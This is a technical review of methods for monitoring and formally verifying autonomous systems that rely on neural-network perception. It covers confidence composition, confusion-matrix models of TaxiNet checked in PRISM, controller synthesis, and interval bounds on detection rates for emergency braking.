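A network can also misread familiar images. A partly buried pipeline beside a rock ridge may look much like the training images overall, even though the few pixels that distinguish pipe from rock are ambiguous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters for image classifiers. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of every image, for 27 datasets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector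 missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. It did worse when the images differed in brightness, blur or resolution, or had been deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images cut a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would therefore discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong answers rather than how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

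### Combining the estimates

Ruchkin et al. (2022) developed the proposal into a framework called CoCo, short for confidence composition. It calibrates each monitor and then combines their outputs with one of five functions. The researchers prove limits on the calibration error of the result for two of these functions, the product and the weighted average. They also prove a limit on how far the product can exceed the true probability.

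Suppose no obstacle is in view, A1 and A5 certainly hold, and the monitors give a probability of 0.95 for A2 (motion) and 0.90 for A4 (pipeline readings). If A2 and A4 are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Even if they are not independent, A2 fails in 5% of cases and A4 in 10%, so at least one fails in at most 15% of cases, and both hold with probability at least 0.85. In general, if two assumptions have probabilities p and q, the probability that both hold is at least max(0, p + q − 1) and at most the smaller of p and q.

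| Monitor outputs | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.925 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 and 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.545 |

When both inputs are high, it hardly matters whether the assumptions are independent. The average is above the upper bound in every row, because the upper bound is the smaller input and the two inputs differ. In the bottom row, the average is middling although one assumption has almost certainly failed, so averaging is a poor choice when missing a violation would have serious consequences.

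The product is calibrated if each monitor is calibrated and each assumption, together with its monitor, is independent of the others. Small errors in the monitors then cause limited errors in the product. If the outputs are m₁ and m₂ and the true probabilities are p₁ and p₂, then

m₁m₂ − p₁p₂ = m₁(m₂ − p₂) + p₂(m₁ − p₁)

Neither m₁ nor p₂ exceeds 1, so the error in the product is at most the sum of the two monitors' errors. Errors of 0.03 and 0.05 give an error of at most 0.08, but five monitors each off by 0.03 could give an error of nearly 0.15.

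The position paper says that assumptions about different components are often independent, but dust in the water, its own example, could degrade both sonars at once. If assumptions tend to fail together, multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that they all hold, which is the safer error. If they tend to fail at different times, the product is too high. For example, a detector cannot miss the only obstacle and raise a false alarm at the same moment. If misses occur 20% of the time and false alarms 30%, it makes neither error 50% of the time, but the product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The vehicle's formula avoids this particular problem because it never requires A5 and A6 together.

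Shared failures have the opposite effect when one component backs up another, as with a car's camera and radar. Assuming that the two fail independently then overstates the protection. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of language-model agents on 18,000 missions. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed.

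The bound that doesn't assume independence soon becomes useless as assumptions accumulate. With four assumptions, it is zero once their average probability falls to 0.75. The position paper suggests learning the dependencies from training data or simulations, for example with copulas, functions that describe how variables depend on one another. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if the fitted model is wrong, more data can narrow the range around the wrong value. They instead measure how often components succeed together and compute the worst case consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, using fourteen such measurements instead of ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41.

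### How well the estimates predict violations

Ruchkin et al. tested CoCo on the underwater vehicle and on mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Neural networks controlled both. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations better. This makes sense because a current can push the vehicle off course while the sonar images stay clear, and a perception monitor alone would still report high confidence. Learned functions for combining the outputs did better still, but learning them requires data showing when the assumptions held and when they failed, which is hard to collect on real missions if failures are rare.

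In a later project, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predicted safety directly from camera images, without a verified model or a list of assumptions. They tested eight network designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole-balancing task and a small physical car. Calibration cut one design's error from 7.2% to 0.8% when predicting 60 frames ahead for the racing car, and from 28.0% to 7.5% when predicting 90 frames ahead for the physical car.

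They also used held-out data to put a margin around each prediction. The average margin for the racing car was 0.09, so a predicted 0.80 chance of safety becomes a range from 0.71 to 0.89. The margins covered 96% of the errors on test data, against a target of 95%. But they apply to average safety across groups of similar predictions, so they don't guarantee that any single prediction is accurate.

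Yes-or-no predictions were much less dependable. For the racing car, the best design for predicting 60 frames ahead labelled 17% of unsafe outcomes as safe, and the best for 180 frames ahead mislabelled 34%.

Other recent work is meant to replace part of the estimate with a stronger check. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) infers quantities such as distances from images and computes lower bounds that allow for prediction error, which could help with an assumption like A3. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies the region around a system's current state while the system operates. Such a check could support A1, but it requires the current state, which the underwater vehicle gets from its sonars.

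### A learned estimate of a learned component

The monitors may fail in the same conditions as the networks they monitor. Mao and colleagues measured this with a network that labels racing-car images as safe or unsafe. On ordinary images, it labelled 0.4% of the unsafe ones as safe. On 500 images that differed strongly from its training data, that figure was 53%. Adjusting the network to each new image, so that it gave consistent and confident answers across altered copies of that image, reduced the figure to 7%. In the pole-balancing task, the same method reduced the rate only from 22% to 17%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that calibration "does not turn empirical thresholds into formal guarantees".

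One reply is that the confidence only needs to predict violations well enough to trigger a fallback, such as surfacing. Suppose the vehicle is heading for a violation in one minute out of every 1,000. The confidence falls below the chosen threshold in 90% of those minutes and in 2% of all others. If surfacing always prevents the violation, this fallback prevents 90% of violations. But the vehicle surfaces about 21 times every 1,000 minutes, and only about one of those times is necessary. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a perception monitor in a similar way, weighing the added safety against the loss of availability.

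The reply works if the number is used only as an alarm, but the number can then no longer be claimed as a lower bound on the probability of safety. An alarm should be judged by how often it misses a violation and how often it sounds needlessly, and both rates can change when the water conditions change. The alarm must also sound while a safe response is still possible. For this reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify a threshold, a response and a deadline for each condition they monitor.

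The fallback also has to suit the assumption that failed. If a strong current has invalidated A2, a backup controller that relies on the same motion model may be no safer. Ruchkin and colleagues leave the fallback to future work but suggest that the separate monitors could help identify the cause. Low confidence in A2 suggests a current or a damaged thruster, while low confidence in A4 suggests a problem with the side sonar or the network that reads it. A network that predicts safety directly from images does not show which assumption failed.

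## An aircraft taxiing system verified with measured error rates

The underwater vehicle's monitors estimate during a mission whether perception is accurate. Engineers can also measure a network's error rates beforehand and put them into the model they verify. Verification then gives the probability that the vehicle actually enters an unsafe state, rather than a result about its beliefs. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* to analyse an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway.

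The system consists of a camera, a neural network named TaxiNet and a simple controller. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. Its average errors are 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The controller uses these estimates, as an agent would use beliefs, to steer the aircraft straight ahead, left or right. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

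### A table in place of the camera and network

Nobody can write a formula for every image a camera might take of a taxiway with skid marks, shadows and rain. But the controller never sees the image, so the verification only needs to know what the network reports for each true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into three, with "straight" covering anything within about 11.7 degrees of the line. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing for which they knew the right answers, and counted what it reported. This is the confusion matrix for heading:

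| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Pointing left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Pointing right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the perception model. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network reports "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. In the language of PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, the row becomes one command:

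```
[] he=0 -> 0.675:(he_est'=0) + 0.304:(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(he_est'=2);
```

Here *he* is the true heading and *he_est* the estimate, with 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right.

The size of this model depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network, so the method would work just as well for a network with billions of parameters. Developers can also use the model to see where the network is weak. TaxiNet reports the correct heading band for 70% of images and the correct position band for 62%, and it labels almost a third of straight images as pointing left. The researchers' table shows that it confuses the left side of the line with the right in eight of the about 6,000 images in the two bands next to the centre, although they write that it never does. It confuses headings much more often, labelling 11% of right-pointing images as left.

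### The Markov chain and the query

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for every move from one state to another, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. Each cycle of the taxiing model has three stages:

1. PRISM draws an estimate at random, using the table row for the true position and heading.
2. The controller looks up the action for that estimate.
3. A simplified model of the aircraft updates the true position and heading.

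In the aircraft model, turning right from a straight heading moves the aircraft one band to the right and leaves it pointing right. If it then goes straight on, it moves another band to the right. If it turns left, it points straight again and stays in the same band. If it turns right a second time, it breaks the heading limit.

Because the chain contains the true state as well as the estimate, a user can ask about the aircraft itself:

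P=? [F (he = −1)]

F means "eventually", like ◇ in the AJPF properties, and −1 marks a broken limit. The query therefore computes the probability that the aircraft ever turns too far. A second query computes the probability that it ever leaves the taxiway. Both need a bound on the number of steps. Without one, the result would be 1, because every state in this chain can lead to a failure.

Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight. Because it is centred, the network reports the centre band with probability 0.842, the next band to the left with 0.010 and the next to the right with 0.148. The researchers treat errors in position and heading as independent, so the probability of a given pair of position and heading readings is the product of their separate probabilities.

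| First action | Estimates that lead to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Mostly "centred, straight" | 0.614 |
| Right | Mostly "centred, pointing left" | 0.266 |
| Left | Mostly "right of centre, straight" | 0.121 |

At this starting point, the network gets the position or heading wrong 43% of the time, and the controller takes a wrong action 39% of the time. No single action can break a limit from there, so the aircraft is only at risk of breaking one from the second action onward.

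After a mistaken right turn, the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right. Another right turn breaks the heading limit, but this nearly always requires the network to report "centred, pointing left". From the tables, the probability of that report is 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.036, and rarer estimates raise the total to 0.037. The chance of breaking the limit at the second action is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%. Mistaken left turns add almost nothing, because the network never reported "right" for an aircraft pointing left.

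After one more action, the calculated chance of having turned too far rises to 1.7%. The aircraft can now also have left the taxiway, with a probability of 0.9%. These percentages are only rough guides to a real aircraft, because one wrong turn in the model moves the aircraft a whole band. They are more useful for comparing two versions of the system.

### A guard inside the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a comparison by adding a runtime guard, which rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to misread. A tool called Prophecy learned the guard's rules from a separate set of 5,554 images by finding patterns in the network's internal activity that accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule sets eight conditions on individual neurons, and the network misread all 755 images that met them. When a new image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After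 ten rejections in a row, it aborts, for example by handing control to the pilot.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. Accuracy on these was 76% for heading and 65.78% for position, compared with 69.99% and 62.39% on all images. According to the two published tables, the network had assigned the correct heading band to 840 of the 1,983 images that the guard rejected.

PRISM found lower error probabilities with the guard for both limits. Repeating the calculation above with the new tables gives an idea of how much lower:

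| Probability of | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turning too far at the second action | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Turning too far within three actions | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaving the taxiway within three actions | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Raising accuracy by six percentage points cuts the failures by more than half because it removes many of the errors that matter most. The network now labels 4.8% of right-pointing images as left, down from 10.7%.

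The researchers report that the system very rarely aborts and take this as a sign that the fail-safe works well. If each image fails the guard independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The model also changes the aircraft's position only after an image has passed, so the aircraft stays still while the camera tries again. A real aircraft would keep rolling, so this result is weak evidence about how often it would abort.

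### How far to trust the probabilities

The table entries are estimates from a sample. To account for sampling error, the team used FACT, a tool that computes a confidence interval for the final probability from the counts. FACT could not get beyond N = 4 within two hours, and in the published code N = 4 covers only three actions. PRISM, which uses only the point estimates, took less than a tenth of a second for N = 30.

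Even for N = 4, the researchers had to delete every transition that never occurred in their data. For example, the network reported "right" for none of the 2,101 left-pointing images, but the true rate could be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers compared the intervals with and without these transitions for one property at N = 3 and found very little difference.

A confidence interval accounts only for the limited number of images. The analysis also assumes that the images are representative, meaning independent draws from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and that those conditions don't change over time. In a talk on this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responds to the worry about unrepresentative data by calling this an average-case analysis and saying that the system should at least be safe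 in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, so the analysis can give a reason to reject a system but is not enough to approve one.

The chain adds the assumption that errors in successive images are independent once the true position is known. The failure at the second action requires two reports of "pointing left" in a row. If a shadow on the taxiway causes the first, it may well cause the second. If the cause always persisted, the chance of turning too far would be about 26% instead of 1%. The published counts treat each image separately, so they can't be used to check whether errors persist from one image to the next.

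### Working backwards to what the network must get right

The same group also looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on measured error rates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out of the model and let the estimates take any value at any moment. A model checker confirms that the controller is safe if every estimate is correct. With arbitrary estimates it is obviously unsafe, so an algorithm works out which estimates to forbid:

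1. It combines the controller, the aircraft model and the safety limits into one system, in which breaking a limit leads to an error state.
2. It works backwards from the error state and also marks as errors any states from which the aircraft's own movement could lead there, whatever the network reports next.
3. It merges the histories that look the same to an observer. If any history in a group could end in an error, the whole group counts as an error.
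4. It removes the error states. The remaining sequences of estimates are the allowed ones.

The result is the weakest assumption about the network that keeps the system safe, so the system can break a limit with any network that violates it.

If the observer can see the true position as well as the estimates, the algorithm gives requirements for single images. In a version with three position bands, an aircraft on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right has to turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so, although two of those three are wrong. The network may therefore report "centred, pointing right" without causing harm. If the aircraft is on the right side but pointing straight, six of the nine estimates are acceptable. These requirements are much weaker than the correct-sensor assumption, and the industrial partner has used such requirements to specify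 what the network must do.

During operation, nobody knows the aircraft's true position, so a runtime monitor has to rely on the network's estimates alone. The researchers generated a second assumption for this monitor, with only seven states. The assumption guarantees safety in the model even if the network is wrong every time, which seems impossible for a monitor that reads only the network's output.

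The explanation is that the monitor can calculate the aircraft's position even if the estimates are wrong. The starting position is known, and each estimate determines the controller's command, which determines the next position. In effect, the monitor navigates by dead reckoning and stops the aircraft before a command would break a limit. The published sizes fit this explanation. The smallest monitor has one state for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely be in, and with 101 position bands the monitor has 301 states, two fewer than the number of combinations. So the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model rather than the network. A gust of wind or a slippery surface would make the calculated position drift from the true one, and the monitor would not detect the error.

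A monitor like this can also stop the aircraft often. Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to compute the probability that the assumption fails, and found that this probability approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. With the error rates in their code, an aircraft that starts centred and straight has about an 8% chance of being stopped at its second command.

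### A controller designed around the error rates

The methods so far take the controller as given. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method that searches for a controller suited to the network's errors. DeepDECS starts with a Markov model of the system with perfect perception, then adds the network's estimate as a separate variable and lets the controller use only the estimate.

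Like the TaxiNet guard, DeepDECS checks individual images, but it doesn't discard an image that fails. The controller receives both the estimate and the result of the check, and can act more cautiously when the image fails. The developers therefore need a separate confusion matrix for each combination of results, which means two matrices for one check and eight for three.

The example in the journal version, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, is a robot that carries goods through a warehouse. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on course to collide with another moving machine, and the controller decides whether to proceed or wait. The robot must finish its journey without a collision with a probability of at least 0.9:

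P [¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9

U means "until". One of the checks is whether the network's score, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8.

To illustrate the possible gain with invented counts, suppose that in 100 cases where the robot is heading for a collision, the network reports "clear" 20 times, but only 4 of these reports pass the check. In 100 cases where the way is clear, it reports "clear" 85 times, and 70 of these reports pass.

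| The robot proceeds after | Collisions it drives into, per 100 | Needless waits, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any report of "clear" | 20 | 15 |
| Reports that pass, and half of those that fail | 12 | 22.5 |
| Only reports that pass the check | 4 | 30 |

None of these rules is best at both aims. DeepDECS searches for all the controllers that meet the requirement and cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on the other. Developers then choose among them. For small problems, DeepDECS can try every controller. For larger ones, it uses a genetic algorithm, which may miss some of the best controllers.

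Calinescu and colleagues prove that if the network can give the same answer, with the same check results, in two different true situations, then there are requirements that a controller with perfect perception could meet but no controller using this network can. They also prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. This second theorem assumes that the measured frequencies are exact. In practice, each extra check divides the same test images among twice as many matrices, so the individual entries become less reliable.

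A controller tuned to one network's errors may not suit an updated version of that network. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes an extension that measures the updated network's errors and synthesises a new controller while the system runs.

### Separate tables for bright and dark images

The 2023 study of TaxiNet used one table of error rates for all lighting conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the same images into bright and dark sets and made a table for each. The network's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. In the dark images, the network labelled a centred, straight aircraft as pointing left more often than it gave the correct label. The new tables cover position and heading jointly, so the analysis no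 longer assumes that the two errors are independent.

A scenario combines one lighting condition with a fixed number of steps, which is 20 for TaxiNet. Watson and colleagues reduce each scenario to a summary with two parts. The matrix *A* gives the probability of ending in each safe state, for every possible starting state. The vector *b* gives the probability of a failure along the way. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

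(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

The second part adds up the ways the aircraft can fail. It can fail in the first scenario, or survive the first and fail in the second from whatever state it ended up in. Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds, and after that, analyzing a long journey takes only a few matrix multiplications.

The table below gives the highest probability of failure over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting centred and straight.

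| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The single table is roughly right as an average. If half of all journeys were bright throughout and half dark, about 29% would fail. However, the table makes the system look ten times worse than it is in good light and hides that it is unusable in the dark. An operator who saw the separate results could restrict the system to daylight, but the pooled figure gives no reason to do so.

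Watson and colleagues also give a rule for journeys of unknown length. Suppose that, from any starting distribution that meets a condition φ, a scenario fails with probability at most ε, and that the aircraft's distribution meets φ again if it survives. Then a journey of *k* scenarios that starts from such a distribution fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If several types of scenario satisfy these conditions with the same φ and ε, the bound holds for any order.

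The paper's small example has two safe states, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The condition is that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The paper gives a bound of 0.15, but the worst permitted start fails with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. This error in the example doesn't affect the rule.

For TaxiNet in bright light, the rule works with ε = 0.01, so the probability of any failure in ten scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the researchers use ε = 0.306, and the bound is 84% for five scenarios. They warn that all their error probabilities should be "taken with a grain of salt" because the models are simplified. The method also needs an expert to list the conditions in advance, and within each condition it makes the same assumptions about the images as before.

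### Replacing the controller with a BDI agent

TaxiNet's controller is a lookup table with 15 entries and no memory. A BDI agent for the same aircraft might also believe that it has clearance to taxi, that another aircraft is crossing ahead or that a brake is faulty, and it would keep these beliefs from one image to the next. The Markov chain would have to include the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as well as the true state. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have about a million combinations for each of the aircraft's 15 states, although the agent's plans would make many of them unreachable. A scenario summary needs a row and a column for every state that remains.

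The perception model also becomes harder to measure, because it would have to give the probability of every combination of perceived beliefs in every true situation, and 11,108 images are too few to estimate them all. Engineers could measure the probabilities for each belief separately and multiply them, as the first TaxiNet study did with position and heading, but this assumes that the errors are independent, and one dark image may produce several false beliefs at once.

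Memory can make perception errors less or more harmful. An agent could wait for two matching images before it turns, but this helps little if errors persist from one image to the next, as with the pedestrian detector's voting over frames. In their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that many methods model perception one image at a time, and they list sequences of images as future work. This gap matters more for a BDI agent because its decisions depend on sequences.

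Persistent beliefs can also prolong an error. Suppose the network falsely reports a crossing aircraft in 1% of images, and the agent keeps that belief until a controller confirms that the way is clear. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of acquiring the false belief within 100 images. The error rate for single images is therefore a poor measure of how much time the agent spends believing something false.

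The methods for generating assumptions and controllers would need changes as well. The weakest assumption depends on how the agent reacts to each estimate, so the assumption would have to take the agent's memory into account, and a new plan could change it. DeepDECS would have to choose an action for every combination of beliefs, which is impractical. It would also replace the readable plans that people wrote and AJPF verified. Keeping those plans and using DeepDECS's search to set a few numbers, such as the score at which the abstraction engine adds a belief, would be more promising.

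In return for the extra work, engineers could ask about beliefs and facts in the same query:

P=? [F (believes_on_taxiway ∧ ¬on_taxiway)]

AJPF can't compute the probability that the agent ever believes it is on the taxiway when it is not, because AJPF's search includes neither the true position nor any probabilities. AJPF could instead be used to check that the agent decides correctly for every set of beliefs, and PRISM to estimate how often the beliefs are wrong and what happens when they are. Mitra and colleagues point out that developers keep retraining their networks. After each retraining, the AJPF proof would still hold as long as the agent's code and its possible inputs stayed the same, but the team would have to measure the error rates and run PRISM again.

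## An emergency braking system verified with bounds on its error rates

The TaxiNet studies leave two problems with measured error rates unsolved. First, some errors matter much more than others, since missing a pedestrian at ten metres is more dangerous than missing one at eighty. Second, a rate measured on a few hundred images may be lower than the true rate. Work on simulated cars that must stop for a pedestrian or an obstacle has made progress on both problems.

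### A car that has to stop for a pedestrian

In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) analyse a car on a road of 65 cells. Beside cell 57 is a stretch of sidewalk with a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. In each step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, and it can change its speed by one. It must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop earlier. One of these requirements is

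□(¬pedestrian → ¬(in cell 56 ∧ speed = 0))

Like the TaxiNet queries, this requirement concerns the true situation, not the car's beliefs.

The controller treats each report from the classifier as true. It brakes to stop in cell 56 if the report is "pedestrian", slows to speed 1 if it is "object", and speeds up if it is "empty". The researchers turn the classifier's confusion matrix into a Markov chain, much as in the TaxiNet analysis, and a model checker computes the probability that the car meets its requirements. In their example matrix, the classifier reports a real pedestrian as "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, as "object" with probability 2/15, and as "empty" with probability 3/15.

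A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only the last report matters, and it stops for the pedestrian with probability 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has to brake in every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells takes it exactly to cell 56. The report "object" also slows it down, so either report will do for the first nine steps, but the tenth must be "pedestrian":

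(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

The paper prints 0.895 for this product, ten times the correct value. With the correct value, the classifier stops the fast car in about one run out of eleven, compared with two out of three for the slow car.

### Precision against recall

Developers usually judge a detector by its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it reports, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are right. Raising one typically lowers the other. Badithela and colleagues built matrices from different pairs of values to see what each pair does to the whole car. For a car with a top speed of 1, their construction gives these results for two illustrative detectors:

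| Detector | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on past another object |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 0.6, recall 0.9 | 90% | 70% |
| Precision 0.9, recall 0.6 | 60% | 97% |

Developers of safety-critical systems often favour recall. Here that produces a car that stops for three in ten harmless objects, although its requirements also forbid unnecessary stops. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either precision or recall cannot satisfy all the requirements.

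Another drawback of precision is that it depends on how common pedestrians are. The 0.6 in the table is for a setting where pedestrians, other objects and empty sidewalks are equally common. If only one scene in 100 has a pedestrian, a detector with the same error rates has a precision of about 3%. The probabilities in the confusion matrix stay the same because each applies to a given true state, so they are the better input for verification.

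### Counting the errors that affect the decision

A single confusion matrix for all distances can be misleading, because whether a slow car stops depends on what the detector reports at close range. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) make a separate matrix for each ten-metre band. They tested a camera-based detector, YOLOv3, on the public driving dataset nuScenes. Within ten metres it found 31 of 152 pedestrians, and the car met its requirements only about 20% of the time at a top speed of 1. At low speeds, the separate matrices gave about twice the probability of meeting the requirements that a single matrix did. They hadn't trained the detector on nuScenes, because they wanted only to demonstrate the method.

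They also changed what the matrix counts, because a car that stops for a group of four pedestrians does not need to detect all four. The rows and columns of a proposition-labelled matrix are combinations of statements such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". This suits a BDI agent, whose guards test such statements. Two statements need four rows and four columns, and ten need 1,024 of each.

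*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, shows how much the choice matters. It gives counts for PointPillars, a lidar detector, on nuScenes. These are the results within ten metres:

| What counts as one case | Cases | Reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 2,907 | 64% |
| The whole area around the car, if it contains only pedestrians | 520 | 72% |
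| Each car-width patch of that area, if it contains only pedestrians | 1,004 | 65% |

The 72% figure overstates the detector's performance. Lidar covers all directions, so detecting somebody behind the car makes "there is a pedestrian" true even if the detector has missed somebody in front. Dividing the area into patches about as wide as a car removes most of this effect.

The wording of the requirement needs as much care. The pedestrian formula printed in 2023 requires the car to be stationary whenever it is in the cell before the crosswalk. A car that moves three cells at a time can skip that cell, drive past the pedestrian and still satisfy the formula. The 2021 version prevents this by also covering the cells beyond. The published probabilities fall as speed rises, so the software probably used a stricter version than the one in print.

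The thesis chapter also works backwards, from a target for the whole car to a requirement on the detector. For a recall *r* of at least 0.6, sampling showed that the car meets its pedestrian requirement with probability at least 1.58*r* − 0.622. The target is a probability of 0.99 × (1 − 0.1*d*) when the crosswalk is *d* units away. Combining the two gives

r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector therefore needs a recall of about 96% at one unit and 71% at five. The target falls to zero at ten units, so it is an illustration and not a standard that a regulator would accept. With randomly generated matrices, the car was almost certain to succeed only when recall exceeded 99%. According to the chapter, its results for real detectors are far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of such systems, partly because of the lack of tracking, which could keep a record of a detected pedestrian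 through a frame where the detector misses them.

### How a point estimate can pass an unsafe car

These calculations take the measured frequencies as the true error rates. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 1%. In a test on 300 images of obstacles, it has about a 5% chance of missing none, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The measured miss rate is then zero, and a model checker that uses it will compute a zero probability that a miss causes a collision.

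The same problem can occur with less extreme test results. Suppose a car has two chances to detect an obstacle and must succeed at least once to stop in time. Tests put the detection rates at 0.70 and 0.94, which gives a probability of stopping of 1 − 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.982. If the requirement is 0.97, the car passes. But if the true rates are 0.60 and 0.90, the real probability is 1 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.96, and the car should have failed.

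Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each measured rate with an interval. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system on a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. The controller uses two numbers:

- The time to collision is the distance divided by the speed. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, it is 2.5 seconds.
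- The warning index is the distance left after subtracting the braking distance, divided by the distance the car covers in a driver's two-second reaction time.

The car brakes fully when both numbers are at or below their thresholds, and lightly when only one is. If the detector does not report the obstacle in the current image, the car does not brake, even if it was already braking. The requirement is □(d > 5), where *d* is the true distance to the obstacle in metres. Every run ends with the car stopped or crashed, so this query needs no step limit, unlike TaxiNet's.

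### From images to intervals

The method first divides the car's possible states into bins, here by distance to the obstacle, and counts the detections and misses in each bin.

The second step computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin. This interval contains every miss rate that the test result does not make implausible. For 95% confidence, its upper end is the rate at which so few misses, or fewer, would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the rate at which so many, or more, would occur only 2.5% of the time. If *n* images contain no misses, the lower end is zero and the upper end *p* solves

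(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

For 300 images, *p* is about 1.2%. The simpler textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, would have zero width here, so using it would be the same mistake as using the point estimate.

One interval has up to a 5% chance of excluding the true rate. With twenty bins, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be much higher, about 64% if the intervals fail independently, each 5% of the time. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 5% among the bins, so each of the twenty intervals may fail only 0.25% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Dividing the 5% changes 0.025 in the equation to 0.00125 and raises the upper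 end for 300 images to about 2.2%.

More bins also leave fewer images in each. Here is what 6,000 images without a single miss would establish, if they were spread evenly:

| Number of bins | Images per bin | Highest miss rate in each interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 0.44% |
| 20 | 300 | 2.2% |
| 60 | 100 | 7.5% |

This makes one large bin look attractive, but a large bin mixes easy images with hard ones. In the researchers' synthetic test, the probability of detection at distance *x* is

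1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

The detection rate is 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. The average over a bin that covers both distances is 50%. With 4,000 evenly spread images, the interval would run from roughly 48% to 52%, which excludes the true value at both ends of the bin. Collecting more images would only narrow the interval around the average. A braking car particularly needs early detections, which happen at the far end of the bin, where the average overstates the detection rate.

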